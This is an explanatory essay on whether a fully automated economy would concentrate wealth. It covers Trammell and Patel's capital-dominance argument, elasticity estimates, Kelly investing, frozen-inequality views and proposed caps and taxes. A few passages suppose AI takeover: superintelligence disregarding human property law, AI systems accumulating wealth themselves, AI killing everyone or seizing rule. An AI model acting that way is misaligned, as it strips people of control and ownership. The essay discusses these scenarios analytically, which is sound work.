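# Would a fully automated market economy limit the concentration of wealth, and what upper limits on wealth have been proposed?

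## How wages have spread income, and what full automation would change

People in a market economy get income by working for pay or by owning something that earns money. Ownership is far more unequal than income, but most households share in economic growth because firms need workers and have to pay them. In the second quarter of 2026, Americans earned wages and salaries at a yearly rate of about $13.5 trillion, compared with $4.7 trillion in income from assets, according to *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (Duprey, 2026).

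If machines could do all productive work, firms would no longer need to hire anyone, and wages would stop spreading income. Income would go to whoever owned the machines, and a household with only its labor to sell might get very little. Writers disagree about whether markets alone would then keep a small group from owning nearly everything. Some expect ownership to concentrate without limit, some expect each owner's share to stay where it started, and some expect competition and the breakup of fortunes to stop concentration short of the extreme. Others think private property itself would not survive. Proposals for limiting wealth include legal caps on what one person may own, caps on AI companies' profits, publicly owned investment funds and very steep taxes.

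### Capital and labor in a small economy

Capital is everything productive other than labor, such as machines, software, buildings and land. The capital share is the part of total income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labor share is the rest, which goes to workers. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel write in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the capital share in developed countries has ranged from 20 to 40 percent.

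In a simple example economy, 100 workers and 100 identical machines produce $10 million worth of goods a year. Competition sets the pay for each worker and each machine at roughly what the last one adds to output, say $70,000 for a worker and $30,000 for a machine, so the capital share is 30 percent. A machine costs $200,000 and loses $10,000 of its value each year to depreciation, as it wears out or better models replace it. That leaves the owner $20,000 a year, a return on capital of 10 percent of the machine's cost.

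Suppose the owners save their profits and build another 100 machines. How far the price of machines must then fall relative to labor depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily firms swap capital for labor when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of machines leads firms to use only 0.5 percent more machines per worker. To get firms to use twice as many, owners must accept a 75 percent cut in that price. At an elasticity of 2, a 29 percent cut is enough.

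| Machines | Elasticity | Output | Pay per worker | Earnings per machine, before depreciation | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | any | $10.0 million | $70,000 | $30,000 | 30% |
| 200 | 0.5 | $11.8 million | $96,900 | $10,400 | 18% |
| 200 | 2 | $12.6 million | $78,700 | $23,800 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | $14.2 million | $141,600 | $6 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 2 | $136.9 million | $259,000 | $11,100 | 81% |
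| 10,000 | infinite | $307.0 million | $70,000 | $30,000 | 98% |

These numbers follow from a standard formula, Y = (0.3K^ρ + 0.7L^ρ)^(1/ρ). K and L are the numbers of machines and workers as multiples of the starting 100, Y is output as a multiple of $10 million, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity. The capital share is 0.3K^ρ divided by the sum inside the brackets. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so K^ρ shrinks as K grows, and the capital share falls. When σ is above 1, the share rises as K grows. When σ is exactly 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case), the share stays constant.

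The rows for an elasticity of 0.5 show why accumulating capital has tended to correct itself. The owners have twice as many machines as before but earn less from them in total, $2.1 million instead of $3 million. Each decision to build still made sense for the person making it. Whoever built the 101st machine, for example, gained almost $30,000 a year, while the resulting loss was spread across everyone else's machines. But after depreciation the return has dropped from 10 percent to about 0.2 percent, and in practice people would stop building well before that. Meanwhile wages have risen by 38 percent, although the workers saved and invested nothing, because the new machines can't run without them.

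### Piketty's claim and the evidence from history

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless governments redistribute strongly, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Wars and spendthrift heirs interrupt this process only temporarily. In Project Syndicate's *Piketty vs. Piketty*, the economist Brad DeLong summarizes the history behind Piketty's argument. On this view, the Gilded Age before the First World War, with its inherited fortunes and politics dominated by the rich, was capitalism in its normal state. The more equal decades after 1945 were an exception, and North America and Europe have been drifting back since the 1980s.

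Rich savers can take a growing share of national income in this way only if returns don't fall much as capital accumulates. This requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, and most of the evidence puts it lower. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They put the long-run elasticity for the whole US economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and reject the Cobb–Douglas value of 1 throughout. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, gathered 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two weaknesses of method.

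The range from 0.3 to 0.87 is wide, and Knoblach and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how researchers model technological change, which nobody observes directly. Still, both reviews arrive at estimates below 1, which is what matters here.

Trammell and Patel give other evidence that production has needed both capital and labor. The capital share has stayed roughly constant for centuries, as one would expect if both are needed, but this would be an odd coincidence if capital could simply replace labor. Inventors have also worked mostly on saving labor, which suggests that labor has been the scarce input. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 equivalent robots, by contrast, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better. Finally, the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady pace, whereas each new technology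 should have permanently raised the growth rate if capital could multiply usefully without more workers.

Piketty had some evidence that capital substitutes easily for labor. In the middle of the twentieth century, Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since, and the capital share also fell. With an elasticity of substitution below 1, it should have risen. The economist Matthew Rognlie replied that the pattern depends on what one counts. As Trammell and Patel report, when Rognlie allowed for depreciation and changes in the price of capital goods, and left out housing, capital and the capital share moved in opposite directions in both countries. Leaving out housing is reasonable for this purpose because a house provides shelter with hardly any labor, so a rise in what owners earn from houses is little evidence of whether machines can replace workers.

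DeLong places Rognlie in a tradition going back to John Maynard Keynes, who expected abundant capital to bring about the "euthanasia of the rentier", the slow disappearance of people who live off scarce capital. Asked whether that would happen, DeLong answers with "an unequivocal 'perhaps.'"

The hesitation seems right, because the critique concerns how income divides between owners and workers and leaves open how ownership divides among the owners. The richest 1 percent of American households increased their share of household wealth from 22.8 percent in 1989 to 32.5 percent in mid-2026, while labor was still scarce, according to Federal Reserve figures that Herbst (2026) cites in *Fourteen to One*. The estimates also describe economies whose machines needed operators, so they cannot settle what happens when machines need none.

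### What full automation means

In its strongest sense, full automation would mean that nobody works. The question about wealth also arises under a weaker sense, in which people may still work but production does not need their labor, because capital is abundant and every good and service has a close machine-made substitute. For example, some diners may keep paying extra for a human waiter, who earns a wage, but restaurants would still operate without human waiters.

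Full automation requires substitutes for human workers, and those substitutes must be plentiful. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots able to do essentially all the work people do, would supply the substitutes but would not make them plentiful overnight. While robots were scarce, firms would still have reason to hire people. Partial automation could even favor workers. Trammell and Patel point out that if AI made most things cheap but a few important services still needed people, spending would shift toward those services and labor's share of income might rise. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

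This self-correction fails once labor is no longer a bottleneck. The last row of the table shows the limiting case, in which machines and workers are perfect substitutes. Each machine earns $30,000 whether there are 100 or 10,000, so returns don't fall as owners add more. Wages stay at $70,000, and the capital share rises to 98 percent. (If machines also got cheaper, competition would lower wages too.) A long-run state in which the capital share approaches 100 percent is called capital dominance. Trammell and Patel expect it to leave the wealthiest savers and their heirs owning almost everything unless governments tax capital heavily.

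That forecast depends on more than a high capital share, and debates on the subject often fail to distinguish between the capital share, the distribution of capital and people's living standards. If each of the 100 workers in the small economy owned one machine, they would all have equal incomes even with a capital share of 100 percent. Conversely, in Trammell and Patel's example, two firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality because carrots account for so little of the country's income.

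Full automation would make income depend more on who owns assets. Trammell and Patel estimate the effect using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, the income figure would rise to about 0.75, even if no assets changed hands. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

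Living standards depend on total income as well as on how it is divided. With 10,000 machines and an elasticity of 2, the labor share in the small economy falls from 70 to 19 percent, yet each worker earns 3.7 times as much as at the start. If a household's share of national income falls to a tenth of what it was while the total grows a hundredfold, its income rises tenfold. But a household with no wages or assets gains nothing from growth unless someone gives it money. One can therefore expect extreme concentration without expecting poverty, and may then object to concentration more because of political power than because of consumption.

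### Who owns American wealth in 2026

If the capital share rose sharply, the gains would go to people who already own capital. The Federal Reserve's quarterly wealth accounts are the best regular source on who those people are in the United States. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) gives the shares of net worth for the second quarter of 2026. The stock figures are approximate because they combine second-quarter holdings at the top with first-quarter shares for everyone else.

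| Households | Share of net worth | Share of stocks and stock funds |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | about 51% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | about 37% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | about 12% |
| Poorest 50% | 2.3% | about 1% |

The 32.5 percent share is the highest since the series began in 1989. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that the top 0.1 percent held 15 percent of all household wealth and that their fortunes have more than doubled since 2019, while those of the rest of the top 1 percent grew by 68 percent.

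Shares in companies are the form of capital closest to the machines in the example, and middle-wealth households own a smaller portion of them than they used to. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth held 17.2 percent of stocks in 1989, 21.2 percent at their peak in 2002 and 11.6 percent in early 2026. Only 19 percent of families owned individual stocks directly in 2025, with a typical holding of $30,000, according to *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren 2026). Many more own some through funds and retirement accounts, but about 42 percent of Americans had no stocks of any kind in 2022, by Trammell and Patel's figures. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the country, and a modest house is of little use in automated production.

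Some of these numbers are less certain than they look. The Federal Reserve surveys families only every three years, and its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that it forecasts their balance sheets for the quarters after the latest survey. Federal Reserve data gave the poorest half 1.1 percent of all stocks in the first quarter of 2026, but Duprey's second-quarter amounts, $374 billion for the bottom half and $32.9 trillion for the top 1 percent, imply about 0.6 percent. A fall of nearly half in three months looks more like a revision than a wave of selling, so the widely repeated ratio of 88 to 1 between those amounts deserves some caution. The finding that the richest tenth own close to nine-tenths of stocks does not depend on that ratio.

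Sanders and Khanna (2026), in *The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act*, counted 938 American billionaires who together held $8.2 trillion, a little under 5 percent of household wealth. They put Elon Musk's fortune at $833 billion. Musk became the first trillionaire in June 2026, when his rocket and AI company SpaceX listed its shares (Stateline, *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*, 2026). A trillion dollars is about half a percent of what American households own, which is still far from one person owning nearly everything.

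The AI company Anthropic followed with its own listing on November 19, 2026, a day after raising $81.3 billion in the largest share offering on record. At that day's closing price, its founders and employees, about 5,300 people, held stakes worth $433 billion. That was slightly more than the combined net worth of the poorest third of American households, some 45 million families, a comparison Herbst takes from a chart by the financier Steven Rattner. It held for one day. The shares fell 8.5 percent that Friday, which would cut the same stakes to a little under $400 billion. The Federal Reserve's latest figures end in June, before the listing, but they include shares in private companies, so the listing mostly put a market price on wealth that these people already had.

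## The case that ownership would concentrate without limit

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argue that without a global and steeply progressive tax on capital, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when machines become able to substitute for workers, or to their heirs. Within that group, they expect the owners to be those who save the most and invest for the very long run. When Patel cross-posted the essay, he described the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors as "controlling all the galaxies."

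Their whole argument depends on the old self-correction, where accumulating capital lowers returns and raises wages, failing under advanced AI. They originally wrote that it "will break," but have since softened this to "is likely to break." The original wording can still be found in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*.

### Growth without workers

Once machines can run without workers, growth follows a different rule. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, gives the simplest version:

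K′ − K = sAK − δK

K is this year's stock of capital and K′ is next year's. A is the number of machines that one machine could build in a year if it did nothing else, s is the fraction of machine time spent building machines rather than serving consumers, and δ is the depreciation rate. Every term on the right side of the equation is a multiple of K, so the stock grows by the same percentage each year, sA − δ, however large it already is.

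The same applies to a single fortune. If someone lives off capital, their wealth grows each year by the rate of return times the share of that return they save. With a return of 10 percent, the wealth of a person who saves 80 percent of their income grows by 8 percent a year, and the wealth of a person who saves 60 percent grows by 6 percent. When labor was scarce, the heavier saver's machines raised the lighter saver's wages and lowered the return on everyone's capital. Under full automation neither happens, so the 2-point gap lasts as long as they keep saving at those rates.

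Higher returns widen the gap even if nobody changes their habits. At a return of 50 percent, the same two fortunes grow by 40 and 30 percent a year. Returns that high are far outside historical experience, but the research organization Forethought has presented an estimate that a self-replicating economy with free labor would double about once a year.

### Would people still pay for human work?

The argument depends on capital's share of income being close to 100 percent, because if wages stayed a large part of income, a household could save from its pay and become an owner again. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) questions that assumption. One reason to doubt it is that people may always want other people to provide some things.

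In a June 2026 conversation with Patel and Trammell, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, described some evidence for this. In an experiment, people offered real money for an art print by either a person or an AI. When only one copy existed, they valued the human print much more highly. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, but the price of the AI print did not change. Imas concludes that people were paying for a connection with the artist.

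Trammell takes the objection seriously enough to build a model in which it wins. Suppose people's satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and human work, L, is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1, so people in this example have no special preference for human work. But the supply of human work is fixed while K keeps growing, and after a point each doubling of K cuts the value of one more unit of K by more than half. Prices follow the value of the last unit. Labor gets 9 percent of spending with one unit of each, 52 percent with five units of K, and 99 percent with ten. By then people have so much of everything else that they spend nearly all their income on concerts, sports and the like.

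Trammell still expects labor's share to fall toward zero, mainly because people keep inventing new things for capital to make. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales has fallen from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth now. The company could restrict supply, but that didn't help because other firms invented new drinks. Similarly, an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would get their fill of horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers, but later generations invented cars and smartphones. People also have limited time. Few commuters would give up their cars for a free horse, and an evening with human performers might likewise become a poor use of time if machines offered something far better.

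Most of this is analogy, and Trammell calls the essay "a collection of arguments of varying rigor." Its best evidence is a 2023 study of the United States by the economist Joachim Hubmer. Richer people spend more of their money on labor-intensive goods, and capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both trends should have raised labor's share of income, yet it fell, which Hubmer attributes to technology. But the study covers a period when production still required human workers, and Imas points out that nobody has good data on how much consumers would pay to keep a human involved.

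Trammell's argument from saving relies on fewer guesses about people's tastes. Suppose one person always wants more capital, perhaps as a philanthropist trying to create as many happy artificial minds as possible. That person saves more than people who feel they have enough, and so ends up with most of the wealth. Nearly 100 percent of that person's spending goes to capital, so the economy's capital share approaches the same level. Two tycoons competing for first place on a list of the world's richest people could have the same effect. On this account, concentrated ownership both results from the high capital share and helps cause it.

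Imas objected that people rarely want wealth for its own sake, and that past tycoons bought things and built libraries. But when Patel and Trammell argued that a few exceptions would be enough for ownership to keep concentrating, Imas answered, "I have nothing to say about that." Ownership could also concentrate if labor's share of income stayed above zero. If that share settled below 5 percent, or if a few star entertainers earned nearly all the wages, most households would still have almost no way to buy assets.

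### Four conditions for inequality to stabilize

A capital share near 100 percent wouldn't by itself make wealth more unequal. According to Trammell and Patel, inequality would level off after full automation if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same share of their income, earned the same return and had no shocks to their wealth, because all fortunes would then grow at the same pace.

For that case they suggest a Gini coefficient of "say, 0.95," as an illustration rather than an estimate. This is well above today's 0.75 for American wealth because they expect the typical household's main asset, its home, to fall behind other assets in value. Land makes up little of a cheap house's value. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

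Company shares should do better, and they are more concentrated. Using 2023 figures, and assuming equal holdings within each wealth group, Trammell and Patel calculate a Gini coefficient of 0.9 for stocks. The same calculation with the mid-2026 figures given earlier comes to about 0.87. Holdings within the top 1 percent are very unequal, so the true coefficient is probably higher in both years, and 0.95 is plausible.

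Trammell and Patel assume equal taxes and no shocks for the sake of argument, but they expect saving and returns to stay unequal. Piketty thought the rich save more of their income because necessities take up less of it. Trammell and Patel doubt this, because richer people save a larger share even among those far too rich to worry about necessities. Their argument doesn't depend on the cause, since people who persistently save more than others for any reason will eventually be among the richest, wherever they started.

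Returns differ between large and small investors partly because some investments have fixed costs that only large investors can easily bear. Among American university endowments, for example, the largest earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Piketty attributed this to better managers and a wider choice of investments. AI could make good advice cheap, but a bigger budget might still buy better advice. Trammell and Patel think the gap in returns could shrink but is unlikely to vanish and very unlikely to reverse.

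### How long it would take

Suppose a group's wealth grows faster than everyone else's by a constant gap g. The ratio between the two then grows exponentially:

group's wealth ÷ everyone else's wealth = starting ratio × e^(gt)

If a group owns 30 percent of all wealth, slightly less than the richest 1 percent of American households own now, the ratio of its wealth to everyone else's is 30 to 70, or 0.43. To own 90 percent, it needs a ratio of 9, which is 21 times as high. If the gap between the growth rates of its wealth and everyone else's is 0.02 a year, this takes 152 years, which is the natural logarithm of 21 (3.04) divided by 0.02.

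| Group's share of wealth | Years with a 2-point gap | Years with a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42 | 8 |
| 90% | 152 | 30 |
| 99% | 272 | 54 |
| 99.9% | 388 | 78 |

Growth that raises everyone's wealth at the same rate does not change these times. If the group's wealth grew by 7 percent a year and everyone else's by 5 percent, everyone else would own 1 percent of the total after 272 years, but would be about 800,000 times richer than at the start.

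By the same formula, the rise in the top 1 percent's share of American wealth since 1989 implies a gap of about 1.3 points a year. That figure can't simply be projected forward, because the membership of the top 1 percent changes. Some people joined by founding companies and others dropped out, so the families at the top in 1989 probably gained less than the group did.

Physical limits could also interrupt the process. An economy that doubled every year would be a billion times its original size after 30 years. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5 percent of income. They expect that share to approach 100 percent if robot factories and solar panels fill the world, though perhaps not for a long time. Returns on machines would then fall, and so would any gap that came from different saving rates. A 10-point gap might therefore close within 54 years, while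 a 2-point gap would have to last for centuries despite wars, taxes and heirs who manage their wealth carelessly.

### Private companies and the end of the founder

The gap in returns exists partly because only some people can invest early. Much of each year's growth happens in young firms that expand fast, largely by taking customers from older ones. Most of these firms are still private, so only founders, early employees and private investors can share directly in that growth. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today, according to Trammell and Patel.

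They link the rise to companies whose value lies in ideas and software. An outsider can count the machines in a factory but can't easily judge a secret technology, and publishing the details would destroy some of its value. Small investors, unlike large ones, can't afford to investigate, so they offer less for the shares. Extreme inequality would make the problem worse. Companies list on a stock exchange to reach more investors, but if a few people had nearly all the money, not many firms would bear the costs of listing "to get access to everyone else's nickels."

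By June 2026, Trammell sounded less worried. He told Patel that private firms made up well under 20 percent of the market value of all but the smallest American companies, and guessed that investing would keep getting easier for ordinary people. AI might help by reducing the burden of the disclosures required of public companies. SpaceX's listing that month and Anthropic's in November fit his guess, but they also show how much of a company's rise in value can come before it lists.

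In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel observe that if large pools of capital earn a higher rate of return, it would be efficient for people to hand all their capital to a few managers in exchange for a proportional share of the returns. This would concentrate control of the capital but would do much less to concentrate income, because small contributors would earn the same rate of return as large ones.

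Founders have helped keep inherited wealth from dominating. Some of the largest new fortunes in each generation go to people who built companies without first being big investors. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once AI systems can start and run companies. The profits would then go to the systems' owners, who could leave the systems to their children like any other asset.

### Heirs, trusts and foundations

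Most people now build up wealth by saving from their wages. They live on the savings in old age and leave behind capital that raises the wages of the next generation. If wages no longer mattered, a child's eventual wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Trammell and Patel point out that if people lived much longer and parents kept their money until death, children might be poor for most of their lives and enormously rich at the end.

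In the past, heirs spent enough family fortunes to break up many dynasties, and foundations gave other fortunes away. Trammell called these events "dissipation shocks" in the conversation with Patel. In a fully automated economy, an heir who spent the family fortune could never earn it back, so families would have more reason to prevent the loss. Trusts can already pay income to descendants without letting them spend the capital quickly, and an AI trustee might follow its instructions more reliably than a human one. American foundations generally have to spend 5 percent of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow the growth of a foundation earning several times as much. The very rich might also live so long that they wouldn't need to leave their fortunes to heirs.

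These safeguards would have to work for a long time. With a 2-point gap, a group needs about five generations to go from 30 to 90 percent of all wealth, and one spendthrift generation could undo much of that gain.

Patel has another explanation for why the Rockefellers don't own everything. Before index funds, nobody could easily buy a small piece of the whole economy. A small fraction of the companies of a century ago account for most of the value created since, so heirs who missed those companies fell behind. An heir can now keep up with economic growth by buying an index fund. But a small saver can do the same, so index funds may help old fortunes last without making them grow faster than others.

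### Kelly investing

Even people who save equally and can buy the same assets differ in how much risk they take. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to stake on a gamble to maximize the expected logarithm of one's wealth, which gives the fastest long-run growth over repeated bets. If a bet pays even money and wins 60 percent of the time, the rule is to stake 20 percent of one's wealth each round, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. After 100 rounds with the expected 60 wins, a Kelly bettor has about 7.5 times the starting sum. Someone who stakes 5 percent each time has 2.4 times the starting sum, and someone who stakes half has 3 percent of it left. Staking everything each time gives the highest average result, but only because of a tiny chance of winning every round, and almost everyone who tries it loses everything.

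Trammell and Patel apply this to ownership, setting aside some technicalities. Suppose everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, and at least some people invest roughly according to the Kelly criterion. Over time, the probability that these investors own at least any given share of the world below 100 percent approaches 1. If the rich also have access to better investments, the eventual owners will be the Kelly investors who started out richest.

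The group of winners in this result could be large. If most people used AI advisers that followed the Kelly rule, most people would be in the group, and the rule would do little to concentrate ownership among them. Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget to get equally good advice eventually. So a small elite would get further ahead only if most people were unwilling to take the amount of risk the rule recommends, or if the elite had an advantage in saving or returns.

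They recommend that people who aren't rich but want a noticeable share of the future take unusually large risks. They concede that most who try will go bust, but argue that cautious investors have no hope of catching up.

### Countries that stop catching up

Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Their many workers had little equipment and became much more productive with imported machines and methods. If machines didn't need workers, underused labor would no longer be an advantage. Trammell and Patel, citing the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, expect each country's income per person to stay roughly in proportion to its starting capital per person.

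That would stop poor countries from catching up, but the gap would widen only if rich countries also saved more, earned higher returns or attracted more investment. Trammell and Patel think this could happen quickly, and that the country attracting the most capital might soon far outgrow the rest of the world combined.

Some countries can use their natural resources to get around the problem. American firms, for example, are building data centers in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, so poor countries would gain little even if they owned all of them. In South Africa, foreigners own about half of the natural resources.

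When Patel asked what countries such as India and Nigeria should do, Trammell advised them to start buying into the returns from AI now, either through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) or by subsidizing their citizens' investments. Even small savings would soon pay for a lot if returns were very high. But poor countries have little to invest, and Patel doubted that owning the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be enough. Imas thought it might be enough if freely available AI models stayed only months behind the best. The gains would then go largely to the companies that use AI, as they did with electricity, and a broad index would include those companies.

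### What the argument takes for granted

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, finds the scenario implausible but agrees that the conclusion follows from its premises. "This is basic math," he writes. He objects to premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated: that people remain the main owners of capital, that they can still make sensible decisions in a world of much smarter machines, and that someone enforces their property claims at any scale, up to whole galaxies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares relying on human property law against a superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

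Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive. But their forecast is for a world without strong redistribution, so it requires politics to stay much the same while ownership changes drastically. Mowshowitz expects that voters who still controlled the state would tax or confiscate the largest fortunes long before a few people owned everything. If voters had lost control, whoever had taken over would decide what happened to property.

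The assumption that owners are human may be the hardest to defend, because the argument about saving applies to AI systems too. If the law let AI systems own property, one that reinvested all its income would accumulate wealth faster than any human owner who earned the same return.

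## The case that inequality would freeze at its starting level

Full automation might instead leave everyone's share of wealth roughly unchanged. A family that was rich when human work stopped mattering would stay just as far ahead of others, who could do little to catch up. L Rudolf L (the pen name of Rudolf Laine) made an influential case for part of this view in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). A modified version of the essay became part of Drago and Laine's longer series, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025).

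### Fewer ways to move up

At present, it is easier to buy machines than to hire talented people. The best people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognize, and often more interested in their project than in their pay. L Rudolf L thinks this is why newcomers with little money can beat rich incumbents. He gives the example of the Wright brothers, who had only the resources of a bicycle shop but beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an airplane. He also wrote that the rocket company SpaceX outdid Blue Origin despite having much less funding for most of its history, but a reader objected in the comments on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that SpaceX had never had less money.

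AI talent would be easier to buy than human talent, because anyone who could pay for the computing power could run another copy of the best system. A venture capital fund might launch hundreds of AI-run startups without looking for human founders. Rudolf expects human achievement in the hard sciences to end too. Politics might change least, since most people probably want human politicians.

Institutions would also lose a reason to invest in people. In the industrial era, states needed skilled workers to compete with their rivals, and they had to listen to workers who could go on strike. An automated state would gain more by spending on AI than on schools. Rudolf thinks democracy is the best protection against this, but notes that only about 13 percent of the world's people live in liberal democracies. He also doubts that governments would choose to reduce inequality, citing *The Great Leveler*,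 a history that attributes large past reductions to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. At best, he expects something like a much richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway, with AI in place of oil.

Many readers thought the essay was about inequality between people, or about whether to save money before AGI arrives. Rudolf added a note to correct them, and later complained in a comment on the essay that "none of that is what I was centrally writing about." He was writing mainly about power. If governments and companies don't need people, they have less reason to treat them well, even if everyone owns the same amount.

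His argument also leaves open how far apart fortunes would end up. If nobody can work their way up, the order of families from richest to poorest may hardly change, but the richest could still gain a larger share of wealth if their fortunes grow faster than everyone else's.

### Equal growth and fixed shares

The blogger Scott Alexander filled this gap when he restated Rudolf's argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025). If everyone has about equally good AI investment advice, everyone earns the same return. All fortunes then grow at the same rate, so each one's share of the total stays the same however fast the economy grows. Strictly, this also requires everyone to save the same fraction of their returns, a condition Alexander leaves out.

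Suppose two fortunes start at $100,000 and $10 million, and both owners earn 50 percent a year and save four-fifths of their earnings. The last column of the table shows how the ratio between the fortunes changes if the poorer owner saves only three-fifths.

| Year | Smaller fortune | Larger fortune | Gap | Ratio | Ratio with unequal saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $10 million | $9.9 million | 100 | 100 |
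| 10 | $2.9 million | $289 million | $286 million | 100 | 210 |
| 20 | $84 million | $8.4 billion | $8.3 billion | 100 | 440 |

When two fortunes grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same, but the gap grows at that rate too. After 20 years the gap is more than 800 times its starting size, although the poorer owner now has $84 million.

People who start with no wealth gain nothing when wealth grows, however high the growth rate. Trammell and Patel write that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, having borrowed against their future wages. Full automation could take away the wages they were counting on to repay those debts.

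The starting level of inequality may also be higher than today's. Alexander points out that inequality could increase sharply just before the freeze, for example if shares in AI companies rose by orders of magnitude relative to everything else. What people owned at the end of that period would then permanently determine their place in the wealth distribution.

### Alexander's doubts and remedies

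Alexander restated the argument partly to question it, and he gives eight reasons why it might fail. Two would make the question irrelevant. AI might kill everyone, or benevolent AI systems might take over and level out wealth. He isn't optimistic about benevolent rule, since AI companies and governments would each want the systems to obey them.

Alexander finds it "pretty likely" that governments would step in. Voters who reject wealth taxes while capitalism still drives growth might feel differently about "immortal unemployed plutocrats." If taxes pushed the return on capital below the economy's growth rate, old fortunes would shrink relative to the economy, which he expects would eventually make everyone equal. But growth in an automated economy comes from reinvested capital income, so someone would have to invest the tax revenue on behalf of everyone else.

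Large families could also break up fortunes. A tycoon with four children leaves each a quarter, and if each of them also has four children, each grandchild gets a sixteenth. With artificial wombs and robot nannies, a rich person could have thousands of heirs. Alexander doubts that this would matter much, because other rich people would not divide their fortunes.

A basic income might create new fortunes. Alexander imagines that everyone receives $50,000 a year and that investments grow a thousandfold annually in the first years of explosive growth. Someone who invests half of one payment has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent everything has just the next $50,000. Anyone who invests the same amount a year later has a thousandth as much, and that ratio persists if all investments then grow at the same rate. The widest gap might therefore be between people who were alive at the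 start and people born later.

He is also unsure whether anyone would notice the inequality. The rich might live on different planets from everyone else, goods might be so plentiful that only prestige items would be scarce, or people might spend their time in virtual worlds of their own design.

As a remedy, Alexander would first try to push AI companies back toward OpenAI's early structure, which capped investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment and sent the rest to a nonprofit. OpenAI was planning to abandon that structure when he wrote. He thought campaigning for a wealth tax was less promising, because powerful people were already fighting hard for one and losing. Another option was to keep the government democratic and trust it to tax fortunes later. The White House, for example, could ask AI companies to build models that obey the government over the company when the two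 conflict. This would help ordinary people only as long as they could vote the government out.

### Would saving and returns be equal?

Trammell and Patel set four conditions for inequality to level off. Two of them are equal saving and equal returns, and neither seems certain to hold. Even AI advice may differ in quality, which could make returns unequal. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran *Project Deal*, a week-long marketplace in which AI agents traded employees' belongings for 69 participants, each with a budget of $100. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker ones didn't notice that they were losing out.

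Competition can't do much to even out the quality of advice if customers can't tell good advice from bad. But haggling over used goods is a poor model of long-term investing, because a better price for the buyer is a worse one for the seller, while a person who buys an index fund doesn't have to out-negotiate anybody.

The cost of advice could matter more. If an analysis costs $10,000 and adds one percentage point to a year's return, it pays for itself only on fortunes above $1 million. Small savers could get around this by pooling their money. Trammell and Patel also expect today's best investors to have an early advantage from what they already know, but think this advantage would fade as the world changed. The Knights Templar, for example, were big investors in their day, but their experience probably wouldn't help them use AI especially well.

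Equal saving is harder to defend. Alexander's own basic-income example has one friend who invests half the money and another who invests none. Saving would also differ at first simply because everyone has to eat. Suppose the two owners in the table still earn 50 percent, but each spends $40,000 a year and saves the rest. After t years, a fortune that started at W dollars is worth

80,000 + (W − 80,000) × 1.5^t

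A fortune of $80,000 earns just enough to cover the spending, so a family that started with less would run out of money. In the first year, the $10 million fortune grows by almost 50 percent and the $100,000 fortune by only 10 percent. The smaller fortune's growth rate rises as spending takes less of its income, so the ratio between the two climbs from 100 to nearly 500 and then levels off. In this case shares of wealth do freeze, but only after becoming much more unequal.

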